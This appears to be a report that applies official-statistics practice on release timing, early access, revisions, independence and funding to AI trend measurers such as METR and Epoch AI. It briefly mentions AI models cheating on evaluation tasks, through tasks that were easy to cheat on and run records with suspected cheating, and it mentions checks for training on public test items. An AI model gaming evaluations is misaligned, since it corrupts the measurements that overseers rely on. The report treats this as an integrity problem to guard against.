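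Kurov and three colleagues also studied 21 US announcements that move stock and Treasury futures, in a 2016 working paper for the European Central Bank. They found evidence of substantial informed trading before seven of them. Prices began moving in the right direction about 30 minutes early, and that drift made up about half of the total price change. At the time, US agencies gave journalists the figures 30 minutes early in locked rooms, so the timing may point to leaks. But traders who had gathered their own data might also wait until the last half-hour, to avoid holding a risky position for long.

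The locked rooms were not secure. A former Labor Department official told Congress in 2012 that one news organization had run a fibre optic line through a department phone closet against instructions. Another had replaced the box that was supposed to cut off its internet connection. A wire service had twice sent data to subscribers early by accident. None of the price studies identifies a person who leaked, but together with this testimony they make a good practical case for keeping the early-access list short. An AI group could start by keeping its own list short, whether or not it accepts the ethical argument.

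### How the OBR published its forecast an hour early

The OBR planned to publish its November 2025 forecast as soon as the Chancellor finished her Budget speech, but people could download it about an hour before she began. *Early access to OBR Economic and Fiscal Outlook* (2026), from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares server logs with the timeline from an earlier investigation for the OBR.

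| Time (UTC) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 25 November, 15:22 | Someone first tries the forecast's web address |
| 26 November, 11:02 | The OBR's web developer receives the document |
| 11:30 to 11:35 | The developer uploads it to an area that everyone involved thinks is private |
| 11:35 | First successful download |
| 11:41 | Reuters reports how much the Budget's tax rises will raise |
| 11:43 | Another outlet's journalist alerts the OBR |
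| 11:53 | Staff and the developer try to remove the file, but heavy traffic slows them down |
| 12:07 | The developer renames the file |
| 12:34 to 13:38 | The Chancellor's speech |

The OBR's website used a plug-in to control downloads. By default, the plug-in hides a file's real address and checks each request against any time limits. On the OBR's site, it ran with an option that lets readers open PDFs in their browser but exposes the real address. The plug-in's documentation includes a warning about this. The address was also easy to guess because it followed the pattern of the previous year's, with "November_2025" in place of "Oct_2024" (BBC, 2025). The Spectator Australia reported that the exposed link bypassed the web host's protection for unpublished files, and that the whole process relied on one outside developer.

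Someone was trying to download the file before it was uploaded. The logs contain 534 failed requests from that period, 520 of them from four internet addresses with the same provider and the same unusual browser signature. Those 520 requests came every 60 to 90 seconds for hours at a time, so they were almost certainly automated. One of the four addresses made the first successful download.

The first investigation found only 43 downloads. The NCSC obtained further logs from a service that stores copies of web pages around the world, and counted at least 24,701. It put full downloads by the end of the speech at 22,347. Renaming the file didn't delete the stored copies, and a few people were still downloading it after four o'clock. Only 13 downloads had succeeded when Reuters published its first alert, so a handful of people may have had market-moving information to themselves for about six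 minutes.

The same thing had happened on a smaller scale in March 2025, when 16 requests succeeded during the Chancellor's speech. HM Treasury's *Budget Information Security Review* (2026) notes that Reuters has publicly said it got that forecast early, and reproduces the alerts Reuters sent at the time. The review found no evidence that the OBR or the Treasury noticed them. Nobody can check whether earlier forecasts were also accessed early, because the logs no longer exist.

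Neither investigation found evidence of hostile hacking or collusion by OBR staff. The OBR's own report called the Budget leak the "worst failure" in the organization's 15-year history, according to PoliticsHome's *Budget Leak Was Worst Error In The OBR's History, Says Investigation*. The report came out on 1 December, the day Hughes resigned.

The NCSC advised the OBR to publish on GOV.UK, the government's main website, which has built-in scheduling. The Treasury published the March 2026 forecast there on the OBR's behalf. In June, the OBR's *Response to the November 2025 Economic and fiscal outlook publication error* (2026) described interim arrangements using both GOV.UK and the OBR's own site. The NCSC's assessment did not consider the OBR's independence. The Treasury says the move gives it no new information, which is true because it already receives the forecast. But if the Treasury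 publishes for the OBR, it also controls when the forecast is released.

HM Treasury also announced that fewer officials would see the most sensitive material, with technical limits on sharing and printing it. It is preparing a protocol with the OBR and the Bank of England for any future early release. The aim is probably to stop some traders from knowing things that others don't, possibly by publishing quickly to everyone.

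Some of the response made the process less open. The OBR decided not to publish its full forecast timetable ahead of the 2026 Spring Statement, although a timetable helps outsiders work out what ministers knew and when. The Treasury also rejected the Dutch approach of publishing a forecast before the Budget, saying that ministers need private space to consider policies. Publishing earlier would at least shorten the time the forecast has to be kept secret.

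The OBR kept lists of the people allowed to read its most sensitive material, but such a list does not protect a file on a public server. An AI group should keep results off its website until the moment of release, and use an outside computer to check that nobody can open them early.

### What METR's staff know before the public

METR's rule for every model is to publish a time horizon estimate once the model is public and METR has an estimate that it "can stand behind". If METR always follows this rule, it cannot withhold an awkward result or delay a striking one until a conference.

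The weak point is deciding when an estimate is reliable enough for METR to publish. Staff may accept a new model's horizon after the usual checks if it is close to the trend line. If it is far below the line, they may look harder for broken tasks or question whether the model had enough computing budget to finish. Each check is reasonable, but results that contradict the trend would be published later, and some might change before publication.

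METR doesn't promise full coverage. It prioritizes evaluations that people use to assess the risks of AI acting autonomously, but sometimes tests a model out of curiosity. Its list of recent models without a published horizon shows some of the gaps, but readers can't tell whether METR has tried to measure those models but isn't yet satisfied with the results.

Developers sometimes let METR test a model before launch, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (METR, *November 2025 progress report*, 2025). The staff who tested it knew something about what the newest models could do before METR added the model's time horizon to its public page on 19 November 2025.

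The developer knows more than METR's staff because it has its own test results and chooses the launch date, which determines when METR's rule takes effect. If it never releases the model, the rule never requires METR to publish anything. A developer that also learned METR's result in advance could write its launch announcement around it, much like a minister with 24 hours' notice. Confidentiality agreements can also cover more than test results, as when OpenAI controlled what Epoch AI could disclose about OpenAI's role in FrontierMath.

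METR already restricts early access tightly. Its February 2026 description of its security lists six levels of confidentiality. Only researchers evaluating an unreleased model can see the model's outputs. They refer to the model by an animal codename such as "playful-panda", even in private conversation, and use a secret copy of the analysis code. New staff practise answering awkward questions, and METR keeps a log of slips and near misses. It even treats confirming that it has no access to a model as a possible leak, because outsiders could work out by elimination which models it can access.

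METR also warns staff about forecasting on public prediction markets when they may have inside knowledge. This is very close to the rule a trend group needs, but METR's published description doesn't mention forecasts in newsletters or on its own website. Cotra was already working at METR when she raised her guess for the end of 2026 to more than 100 hours. There is no evidence that she had seen unpublished results, and METR's restrictions should have kept them from her unless she was working on the evaluation. A dated access record would let METR show this, so readers wouldn't have to assume it.

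### Why a fixed calendar doesn't suit new models

The ONS can announce release dates a year ahead because it knows when each quarter ends, but METR doesn't know when developers will launch their models. METR's update log lists new models on 15 dates between March 2025 and May 2026, with gaps of 1 to 72 days. Even when METR does know a launch date in advance, listing its own release in a calendar would reveal the developer's plans.

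Saving results for fixed dates would also worsen the problem of early knowledge. With one release a quarter, the average result would wait about six and a half weeks. METR calculated a 131-day doubling time for models since 2023, and at that rate the trend would rise by about 27% during the wait. Staff would have that extra time to forecast, trade or talk using knowledge the public lacked.

Fixed release dates would suit the trend better than they would suit results for individual models. METR could publish each model's horizon as soon as it was ready, but update its headline doubling time only on quarterly dates announced in advance. This would make it harder to recalculate the trend on a day when a new result supported someone's forecast.

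### Which rules transfer

No official source applies these release rules to AI, so the case for each one rests on how a trend group works.

METR's publication trigger is a good start, but it needs a list of checks that staff complete for every model, whatever the result. If they want to do an extra check, they should record why before they know how it will affect the estimate. Under the Code, producers should publish statistics as soon as they are ready. A deadline would help with this, and a group that missed it could post a short explanation.

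Coverage is harder to fix in advance because nobody can list models that don't exist yet. A group could name the developers it will cover and define which of their models count, such as the one each developer presents as its most capable. It would report a model's status only after launch, so the list wouldn't reveal whether the group had early access. Setting the rule beforehand would make it harder to leave out models because they seem unlikely to change the trend, as METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) did. The rule might also commit a small group to more evaluations than it can complete, so a list short enough to finish is better than a longer one with gaps.

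An access log should take METR little work, since its systems already control which researchers can see each model's output. The log would need to include outsiders, such as the developer's staff and any funder who hears the result. METR could keep the log private until launch, then publish how many people had access, their roles, and the dates of access. It could give individual names to an outside reviewer.

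Freezing forecasts probably offers the most protection for the least work. Anyone about to test a model would first file any forecasts that depend on the result, then publish no new ones until the result was out. The freeze has to begin before the first test run, because partial results can show roughly where the estimate will end up. Someone who was always testing models might never be free to forecast. That is a loss, but it would fall mainly on the few people who run the evaluations. The US Department of Agriculture can let its forecasters see new crop figures because it locks them in until publication, but no AI group could do that for the week or two an evaluation takes.

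The Code bans ministers' statements in releases. An AI group's release could similarly explain the measurement and its uncertainty but leave out the developer's comments and any forecast by staff. Waiting a day before publishing forecasts would give outsiders time to read the result first. An exception seems necessary when a test reveals a serious danger. The group should then be free to warn the developer or a government immediately, and should record whom it told.

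### A model rule

The periods below are suggestions, and a group should choose ones it can keep to.

1. Every six months, the group names the developers it will cover and defines which of their models count.
2. Within 30 days of a covered model's public launch, the group publishes an estimate or explains why there isn't one.
3. The group publishes an estimate within five working days of the point when the model is public and has passed a written list of checks, which is the same for every model.
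4. The group logs everyone who sees a result early, inside or outside the organization, and publishes a summary of the log with the result.
5. Before the first test run, everyone who will see the results files any forecasts that depend on them. They publish no new ones until the day after release.
6. Everyone else gets the result at the same time, at a standard hour, without forecasts or statements from the developer.
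7. The group updates its headline trend once a quarter, on dates it announces a year ahead.
8. The group may share a result early to warn of serious danger, and records in the log whom it told and why.

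## Publishing methods, revisions and corrections

A group could follow every release rule and still change how it calculates the number it releases. A forecaster's stake in that number is hardest to detect when the method changes. Checking the logs of a test run will reveal a faked result, but a change of method usually comes with a respectable reason, and outsiders can judge only the reason the group gives them.

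Suppose a time-horizon estimate has six flaws. Correcting three of them would raise the newest model's horizon by 5% each, and correcting the other three would lower it by about as much. Staff who expected a higher figure look for problems, find the three that lowered it, and stop looking. Their three corrections are valid, and a reviewer who checked each one would approve it, but together they raise a roughly accurate figure by 16%.

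Measurers sometimes openly choose a method because it helps with forecasting. Cyprus Mail's *ECB refines inflation measures to better capture domestic price pressures* (2026) describes the European Central Bank's review of its measure of domestic inflation, which covers consumer items with little imported content. The bank used to count items with an import share below 18%, but now proposes a 12% threshold because that version forecast better over the medium term. This seems acceptable because the bank's target is headline inflation, which Eurostat compiles, so the bank's economists can't make the indicator look good by changing the outcome. The bank also explained the change in a paper and will apply later updates to the whole historical series. If an AI group redefined the time horizon because the new version fitted its trend better, it would have no such outside test, since the trend consists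 of the group's own time horizons.

### What the Code requires

The UK Statistics Authority's Code requires a producer's chief statistician to approve its methods and any major revision. Producers must warn users before a planned change of method or source, explain its nature and extent, and, where possible, provide a consistent back series, with past values recalculated on the new basis. Other people should be able to get the same results from the same data and methods.

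Errors have a different timetable, since producers correct them as soon as possible. They do so under a published policy and state the nature and scale of the change. A group could avoid giving notice of a change of method by calling it a correction, but a simple test would prevent most of this. Fixing code that didn't do what the published method described is a correction, while changing code that did, because the group now prefers something else, is a change of method.

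Advance notice of a revision helps users and commits the producer to the change before the next results arrive. METR announced its new version 15 days after Cotra made her January forecast. The new version changed Claude Opus 4.5's horizon too little to matter much for her forecast, but a forecaster who had started from GPT-5 would have seen the starting figure rise by more than half.

The Code's glossary defines statistical independence as freedom from conflicts of interest, "including political and commercial pressures". The Code doesn't mention a producer's own forecasts as a threat, but the word "including" leaves room for other conflicts. A group that adopted the Code voluntarily could state that a staff member's forecast is one.

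### Errors in forecasts and errors in statistics

The Scottish Fiscal Commission's *Voluntary Application of the Code of Practice for Statistics* (2025) distinguishes four things that people often call errors. This report adds the AI examples.

| Term | The Commission's meaning | AI example |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast error | The difference between a forecast and the outturn | Someone predicts a 24-hour horizon and METR measures 18 |
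| Forecast revision | Any change in a forecast over time | Cotra raises her guess to more than 100 hours |
| Modelling error | A model doesn't work as expected, perhaps because of a mistake in a line of code | METR's curve-fitting mistake, corrected in March 2026 |
| Publication error | A published figure differs from the one the Commission intended | Someone types 32 minutes instead of 320 |

Since October 2025 the Commission's formal corrections process has covered only publication errors. It reasons that a statistic has an objectively correct value, or at least a range of them, while a forecast is ultimately the commissioners' judgement. For GDP, they look at several models and indicators, sometimes average them, and may then choose a different path because of evidence that can't be modelled. If staff later find a bug in a model, the Commission can't say what the commissioners would have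 decided without it. It still fixes the model for the next forecast, and decides case by case how to tell users about the bug.

This is a fair account of how people make forecasts, but it's also convenient for the forecaster. The Commission could rerun the old model without the bug and publish the difference, with a warning that the commissioners might have offset the bug's effect. The Commission also applies the policy to its long-run projections. The argument seems weaker there, because a projection is supposed to follow from its assumptions.

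An AI group could treat Cotra's median of 24 hours the Commission's way, but it shouldn't treat a time horizon or a fitted trend that way. For those, the group can rerun the code to find out how much a mistake mattered, so it should publish that number.

The Scottish Fiscal Commission's rules for publication errors are easier to copy. An error is material if it exceeds £10 million for income tax and non-domestic rates, or £5 million for other taxes and social security. It is important if it might have changed a budget decision or is politically sensitive. If an error is either material or important, the Commission must correct the documents and publish a note. It would therefore do both for a £7 million misprint in a benefit forecast, but would do so for the same misprint in income tax only if the error was important. Each corrected document contains a version log, and a separate log on the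 website describes the errors.

An AI group might call a change material if it moves any model's horizon by at least 5%, or the headline doubling time by at least a day. It should also call a smaller change material if it affects whether someone's forecast came true.

### What users received with Time Horizon 1.1

METR's January 2026 update was a change of method, although it also fixed faulty tasks. METR increased the number of tasks lasting at least eight hours from 14 to 31 to measure strong models more precisely. Of the 53 tasks it altered, 27 got a new definition, 13 got a new estimate of how long humans take, and 13 got both. The upper end of Claude Opus 4.5's confidence interval fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the central estimate.

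METR also tested the new software on the old tasks, so readers can separate the effect of the new software from that of the new tasks. The figures are 50% horizons in minutes.

| Model | Old tasks, old software | Old tasks, new software | New tasks, new software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 | 60 |
| o3 | 94 | 78 | 121 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 270 | 320 |

o3's figure fell 17% with the new software and then rose 55% with the new tasks, though chance differences between runs account for some of both changes. The first and last columns alone show only the net gain of 29%.

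METR explained the change well by the Code's standards. It published the old and new values side by side and released the data for both versions. It judged that the improvement justified a "slight change in the quantity being estimated". METR mentioned no advance notice in the announcement, but it did warn that it expected to change its methods again.

The back series was only partly consistent because METR didn't retest any model from before 2023. Its long-run trend therefore joins old values for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 to new values for later models. The doubling time stayed at 196 days, but the new method sharply cut the horizons of two GPT-4 versions. If it would also have cut those of the earlier models, a fully recalculated trend would be somewhat faster. METR disclosed the join, which matters most, but the finding "unchanged since 2019" is weaker than it looks.

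Readers quickly turn such trends into forecasts. The forum post *metr time horizons now 10x year* read the update as showing tenfold growth a year, up from about threefold before 2024, and said this suggested a median of three years to artificial general intelligence. The old version's doubling time since 2024 already implied tenfold growth a year, and the new version's doubling time of 89 days implies about seventeenfold growth a year. A forecaster who switched versions without noticing would think AI progress had sped up again.

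### The correction of 3 March

METR's next change was a true correction. Its published method chose the horizon $h$ and slope $\beta$ that made the observed successes and failures most likely. Until 3 March 2026, as METR explained afterwards, the code actually maximized

$$10\,L(h,\beta) - \beta^2$$

where $L$ is the weighted log-likelihood, a score for how well the curve fits the results. The second term penalizes steep curves, so every curve came out a little too shallow. For a strong model, that moved the point where success falls to 50% towards longer tasks, and for a weak model it tended to move it towards shorter ones. The mistake therefore made progress look faster than it was. METR raised the 10 to 100,000, which leaves the penalty with no practical effect.

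This kind of penalty is common in statistics, and another group might have defended it as a choice. METR called it a mistake and lowered its figures for the newest models by up to 20%. This is slight evidence against the idea that METR protects its finding of a fast trend.

METR at first gave users less help than it had in January. Its tracker recorded the correction in one line, without giving its size. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) appears to link to an announcement on X. A full explanation followed on 20 March, with a chart comparing the old and new horizons of every model. The tracker still offers the 2025 series, but not version 1.1 as it stood before the correction, so anyone scoring a forecast made in late February would have to find an older copy of the data. METR was right to correct the figures before finishing its explanation, but it could have included "up to 20% lower" in the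 log.

In its note of 20 March, METR also tested other reasonable methods. They changed the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 most, because its horizon of about 12 hours was closest to the upper end of the task set.

| Change to the method | Effect on the 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Treat every attempt at tasks under 15 minutes as a success | Falls to 9 hours |
| Give all models the same slope | Falls to about 8 hours 20 minutes |
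| Leave out public tasks | Falls to 7 hours 11 minutes |
| Cap all task lengths at eight hours | Falls by 10–15% for recent models |
| Adjust for noise in the human times | Falls by 25–40%, very uncertainly |

The result for short tasks seems absurd, since a model that did better would get a lower score. A few failures on very easy tasks make the curve shallower, so it reaches 50% later, which raises the score.

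Most of these alternatives would have lowered the figure that people quoted. METR published them but kept its existing method. But METR thinks the choice of tasks is a larger source of uncertainty, often a factor of two in either direction, which changing the curve cannot fix.

A group can choose a curve without considering how it affects the trend. METR hid one family of similar tasks at a time, fitted each curve to the rest, and checked how well it predicted the hidden results. The version with the same slope for all models did best. If a group announced beforehand that it would adopt whichever curve did best in such a test, its staff couldn't choose one because it suited their forecasts. They could still influence which curves were tested, so that list needs to be public too.

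### Old scores that move when new data arrive

Epoch AI's index has a different problem, because each new edition can change every score in it. Given its two fixed points, Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, a model with estimated ability $C$ scores

$$130 + 20 \times \frac{C - C_{\text{Sonnet}}}{C_{\text{GPT-5}} - C_{\text{Sonnet}}}$$

In an invented example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet has an ability of 1, GPT-5 has 3 and the newest model has 4, which gives the newest model a score of 160. Epoch then adds a benchmark on which GPT-5 does well, and GPT-5's estimated ability rises to 3.5. The newest model's score drops to 154, although nobody has retested it. At the 15.5 points a year that Cotra used, those six points amount to almost five months of progress. Such revisions most affect models that score above 150, which are also the models that forecasters make predictions about.

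Recalculating everything gives users a consistent back series, which is better than METR's joined trend. Epoch AI has also published its method and logs changes to it. But recalculating doesn't preserve old editions, and *Frontier Lag* relied on its own frozen copy. Epoch AI could spare others from keeping their own copies by leaving each edition online permanently, with a table showing how much of each change came from new results and how much from the new method.

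Large claims now depend on the index. In November, METR reported on how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi writes that the company's progress on the index had been about twice as fast since October 2025 as before. Re-estimating the index could change that ratio if it stretched or compressed the top of the scale.

In June 2026, Epoch AI updated the FrontierMath test to address errors in 42% of the problems. If every error had been a wrong answer in the key, a perfect mathematician could have scored only 58% on the old version. Unclear wording and other faults would affect scores differently, so the 42% figure alone is not enough to rescale old scores.

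The 42% figure shows how widespread the errors were. Users also need the same models' scores on both versions and a count of each type of error, which outsiders can't work out because the problems are secret. Epoch AI could regrade saved answers where only the answer key was wrong, but someone would have to run the models again on any question that changed. The old version also has to remain the standard for old forecasts, because they referred to the uncorrected test. This includes the median prediction for 2025, which was almost exactly right.

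### Secret tests and confidential respondents

Open data and code let outsiders find problems that staff may have missed or preferred not to look for. Nguyen and Fithian could recompute the horizons without seeing most of the tasks. Their estimates predicted held-out results better, and they recommend publishing diagnostic plots beside the horizons as tasks get longer. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) treated the human times as uncertain. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%. AI wrote nearly all the code for that analysis, so such checks are getting easier to do.

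Both checks use METR's tasks as they are, however, so neither can show whether METR was right to remove 15 of them or whether a new scoring program is fair. Someone has to read the tasks to judge either question, but most are secret so that developers can't train their models on them. METR has published the statements and solutions of 34 of its 228 tasks.

Official statisticians also have to balance openness against secrecy. The UK Statistics Authority's Code requires statistics to be open, but it also requires producers to protect information about individuals and businesses, to treat figures before release so that neither can be identified, and to publish their policy on this. The reasons for secrecy differ, though. A survey respondent may suffer if a neighbour learns her income, even after the survey ends. A trend group keeps test items secret to keep its measurements valid, not to protect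 anyone's privacy, so it can publish an item after retiring it, provided that no similar tasks remain in use.

METR also has something close to real respondents in the people it timed. ErnestScribbler suspects that stronger people may have attempted the harder tasks, which could distort the doubling time, and has asked METR for the data to test this. Data with code numbers instead of names would probably be enough, but someone who knows METR's circle of contacts might still recognize a specialist from a single long task.

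A reasonable division would be:

| Open to everyone | Open to an outside checker who promises secrecy |
|---|---|
| Subject, length and code number of each task | Task text, solution and scoring program |
| Each model's successes and failures by task | Full records of the runs, including suspected cheating |
| Human times, where nobody could identify the person | All human times, with each person's experience |
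| Tasks that the group added, altered or removed, with reasons | Both versions of altered tasks, and candidates that the group rejected |

The rejected candidates matter because a selection can be biased even when every task in it is good. The checker should read every altered task and a random sample of the others, and should be free to publish a disagreement without quoting the tasks.

Publishing tasks gives evaluators more reason to check whether a model was trained on them, even when nobody cheats. METR asked Anthropic about Claude Opus 4.6's high scores on public tasks, and Anthropic said that it hadn't trained on them. METR found no sign that the model had memorized the tasks and thinks, plausibly, that it is simply good at the kind of optimization those tasks involve.

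Developers' secrets are harder to handle because the group doesn't control them. For its investigation at Anthropic, METR accepted the company's right to redact nonpublic information. According to *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German repost of METR's text, METR could disclose whether Anthropic had used that right and whether the findings depended much on the redacted information. METR added a table of the evidence it could and couldn't discuss, and admitted that the public had to rely on its judgement more than was ideal. A group with secret tests could publish the same kind of table. It would have less reason to stop there, because it can show its own tests to a checker without asking a developer.

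### A revision notice, and who signs it

Here is a notice that METR could have issued for Time Horizon 1.1. The figures are METR's, but the notice date, the approval, the treatment of forecasts and the outside check are invented.

| Date | Entry | Content |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January 2026 | Change | We will add 73 tasks, remove 15, alter 53 and replace our testing software |
| | Reason | We have too few long tasks, and some tasks are unclear, wrongly scored or easy to cheat on |
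| | Approval | The task lead proposed the change, and a colleague with no live forecast approved it |
| | Forecasts | Version 1.0 will resolve staff forecasts made before today, as far as it can measure the models |
| 29 January 2026 | Effect on Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes before, 270 with the new software alone, 320 with both changes |
| | Effect on doubling time | Since 2023: 165 days before, 131 after. Since 2024: 109 before, 89 after |
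| | Gaps | 19 of 33 models have no new value, for the reasons listed |
| | Old series | Version 1.0 stays online with its data and code |
| | Outside check | A reviewer has read both versions of all 53 altered tasks |

The group should publish the first half before it runs any models on the new tasks. Otherwise staff can see which tasks raise the trend and drop the rest. If the code had an error, the group would skip the waiting period and publish the corrected figures with the size of the effect.

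Notices alone won't be enough as tests come to depend more on opinion. In November 2026, METR released another update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), it adds much longer and more open-ended tasks. In one, AI models designed new evaluations, and METR's researchers scored them and found none useful. A researcher who has predicted slow progress has a reason to mark such work down. Neither Kwa nor Cotra is among the update's 11 listed contributors, but the list doesn't show who approved the methods or did the scoring. Scorers should see human and AI proposals mixed together, without knowing which is which.

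Nobody with a live forecast on a series would decide its method alone. A forecast is live from the time someone publishes or files it until it resolves, and bets count as forecasts. Forecasters could still suggest changes, find bugs and argue for a different curve, but a colleague without a live forecast on the series would have to approve any change in writing. If everyone in the group had one, an outsider would approve the change instead. This rule is weaker than giving three people permanent control of the measure, and even a group of five could follow it. One person could issue an urgent correction, provided that the second person reviewed it within a week and the group published any objection.

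## Funding, appointments and staff interests

Requiring a colleague to approve each change of method works only if the colleague can refuse without losing their job, and if the group can survive financially when a refusal annoys its funders. Official statisticians know both problems well, because governments appoint most of their chiefs and fund nearly all their work.

### The dismissal of the US labor statistics commissioner

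On 1 August 2025 the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) reported weak job growth for July and cut its estimates for May and June by a combined 258,000 jobs. Hours later President Trump fired the BLS commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, claiming without evidence that she had manipulated the figures. BLS named a longtime official, William Wiatrowski, as acting head, according to Axios' *Trump fires labor statistics chief after weak jobs report* (2025).

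The BLS commissioner has no role in producing the job estimates and sees them only shortly before release, according to the American Statistical Association's *The Nation's Data at Risk* (2025). She would therefore have had little opportunity to manipulate them. BLS routinely revises the estimates as more employers send in their returns.

McEntarfer was in the second year of a four-year term, and the Senate had confirmed her 86 to 8, DW reported. The term gave her little protection because US law sets its length but does not limit the president's power to end it early.

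Replacing her took just over a year. Trump first chose EJ Antoni of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, but economists on both left and right objected. The White House withdrew the nomination when it sensed Antoni lacked the votes, according to Smith in *Donald Trump nominates BLS economist Brett Matsumoto to head agency*. Trump then picked Brett Matsumoto, who had joined BLS in 2015 and was on leave at the White House Council of Economic Advisers. The Senate approved him by 51 votes to 47 on 7 August 2026, as Mutikani (2026) reported in *Veteran economist, insider Matsumoto wins Senate approval as BLS commissioner*. Senators voted on dozens of other nominees at the same time, so the narrow margin is poor evidence of what they thought of him.

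Appointing a career economist should reassure people who feared a loyalist. But Matsumoto and his successors know that a bad jobs report can end their careers at BLS, even if they had nothing to do with the number. Georgiou, in *Extracting Statistical Offices from Policy Making Bodies to Buttress Official Statistical Production*, distinguishes direct pressure on statisticians from "self-censure", when they anticipate what politicians want and adjust their work unasked. Self-censure is harder to detect because nobody gives an order that could leak. He counts political attacks as a separate risk, since a false accusation of manipulating the figures can reduce trust and even survey response rates.

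BLS was also short of money. It cut back on data collection in 2025, and by January 2026 about a third of its leadership posts were vacant, according to Smith. A government that underfunds a statistical office may make its first estimates less reliable and its revisions larger, and can then cite both as evidence of incompetence.

### Greece and Argentina

Statisticians can be punished by prosecution as well as dismissal. Andreas Georgiou took over Greece's statistical office in 2010, during the country's debt crisis, and raised the estimate of the 2009 government deficit from 13.6% to 15.4% of GDP. Eurostat accepted the new figure. Greek prosecutors accused him of inflating the deficit and harming the country. Judges dropped the most serious charges more than once, but other judges revived them.

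In 2017 a Greek court gave Andreas Georgiou, the former head of Greece's statistical office, a suspended two-year sentence for breach of duty because he had published figures without putting them to a vote of the office's board. European rules make the head of the office solely responsible for such decisions, so the court in effect punished him for following them. The European Court of Human Rights found in 2023 that Greece had denied him a fair trial. He had left the office in 2015, so a secure term would not have helped him. An AI trend group can't stop a prosecution, but it can promise to pay the legal costs of anyone whom a developer or donor sues over a measurement.

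Argentina's government distorted its inflation figures. In early 2007 it removed Graciela Bevacqua, who ran the consumer price index at the national statistical office, and the index soon showed much less inflation than other evidence did. Between late 2007 and early 2011, an index built from online supermarket prices rose by about 20% a year, while the official one rose by about 8%. The government had a financial motive, because it paid less interest on inflation-linked bonds when the official rate was low.

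Argentina's government fined private economists who published inflation estimates higher than the official figures, so opposition members of Congress began publishing an average of those estimates. The International Monetary Fund censured Argentina in 2013 and lifted the censure in 2016, after a new government rebuilt the consumer price index.

Outsiders could show that the Argentine figures were false because anybody can collect supermarket prices. An AI group's figures would be harder to check, since few others can afford to time skilled people on hundreds of secret tasks. This is a reason to protect the staff who produce the figures before a problem arises.

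### Would a separate branch of government help?

A fixed term protects a chief statistician only if the law limits the grounds for removal and someone other than the appointing politician has to agree to it. For example, the Chancellor can't remove a member of the OBR's committee without the Treasury Committee's consent.

Georgiou (2018), in *The production of official statistics needs to be a separate branch*, dismisses most such safeguards as "patchwork". He wants a separate branch for statistics and compares it to the courts, since a government shouldn't employ the judges who hear cases against it. An independent committee would choose the head of the statistical office, and another would recommend staff pay. The office would control its own hiring and spending, publish audited accounts and not share a building with a ministry.

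He accepts that some pressure and self-censorship would remain, as they do in the courts. His own case suggests another limit, since the judges who convicted him belonged to a separate branch and he still did not get a fair trial. A separate statistics branch would be valuable because it would remove a minister's everyday influence over pay, hiring and promotion, but it would still operate under laws that politicians write and courts interpret.

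An AI trend group is already outside government, so the useful part for it is Georgiou's list of ways an office can depend on its parent, which includes pay, promotion, access to approved funds, shared premises and staff who do other work on the side. A group could check its measurement team against that list. If the head of forecasting sets the measurers' pay, a rule that gives the measurers the final say on tasks will do little to make them independent.

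### Paying for statistics years in advance

The way governments fund official statistics can influence them even when the funding is adequate. Georgiou's *How to fund official statistics production to support statistical principles and ethics* illustrates this with a box on training a dog with food. Small amounts given soon after the desired behaviour teach the dog to please its trainer without being told. Annual budgets work in much the same way. They also let politicians quietly end an unwelcome statistic or have a more compliant producer take it over. The UN Fundamental Principles don't discuss funding. The European code calls for adequate resources but doesn't specify how governments should provide them.

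He proposes that parliament fix the statistical office's budget for six to eight years at a time, with each budget starting five years after the vote. A decision taken in 2022 would cover 2027 to 2033. Assuming elections every four years, at least one would take place before the funding began, so a government could not easily use next year's budget to bargain over this year's figures.

The money would come from a trust fund. Parliament would set the government's payments into it in advance and add a small share of an existing tax, such as 0.15% of value added tax receipts. That share would raise an estimated 0.015% of GDP, or £450 million a year in a country with a GDP of £3 trillion. A committee would pay the office a lump sum each year, in public, and the office would decide how to spend it. The committee would include representatives of parliament, government, unions, business, scientists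 and international bodies.

Nobody can predict what statistics a country will need eleven years from now, so Georgiou says the office could move money between years and the fund should run a surplus to cover emergencies such as a pandemic. He rejects the complaint that his plan would override elections, because a new government could still pass a law to start or abolish a statistic, though it would have to do so openly rather than by cutting the budget.

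That second reply is stronger than the first. The committee is the weak point because government representatives would sit on it and the office would still have to ask it for money every year. A later parliament could also repeal the arrangement. Georgiou's precedent is an American institute that compares medical treatments. Congress sets its Treasury funding ten years ahead, and health insurers pay an annual fee of less than $3 for each person they cover. He cites it only to show that such funding is possible, and it is a fair example.

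The OBR's funding arrangements are much simpler. The Treasury agrees a budget with it for several years at a time and gives it a separate line in the spending plans that go to Parliament. The OBR can also send MPs its own memorandum on its funding. A Chancellor could still cut the budget, but the cut would be visible and hard to explain as a way to save money, because the office costs only a few million pounds a year.

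### Who paid for FrontierMath

The FrontierMath benchmark shows how a contract can give a funder influence without any threat to withdraw funding. Nat Friedman, a technology investor, paid for a pilot. Epoch AI then approached several potential funders for the full benchmark and reached an agreement with OpenAI, which supplied money and technical expertise.

Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* sets out its terms with OpenAI. OpenAI commissioned and owns 300 problems. It has the problems and solutions, except for a set that Epoch AI would hold back. Epoch AI may test any company's models on the problems and publish the results, but needs OpenAI's written permission to share the problems or answers with anyone else. Epoch AI also needed permission to disclose OpenAI's involvement.

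Epoch AI asked for that permission before it announced the benchmark in November 2024, but received it only in the run-up to OpenAI's announcement of its o3 model on 20 December. OpenAI reported that o3 had solved 25.2% of the problems, when no earlier model had solved more than 2%. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports that Epoch AI acknowledged OpenAI's support that day in a footnote to the fifth update of its paper. Epoch AI didn't yet explain that OpenAI owned the problems and had seen many of the answers.

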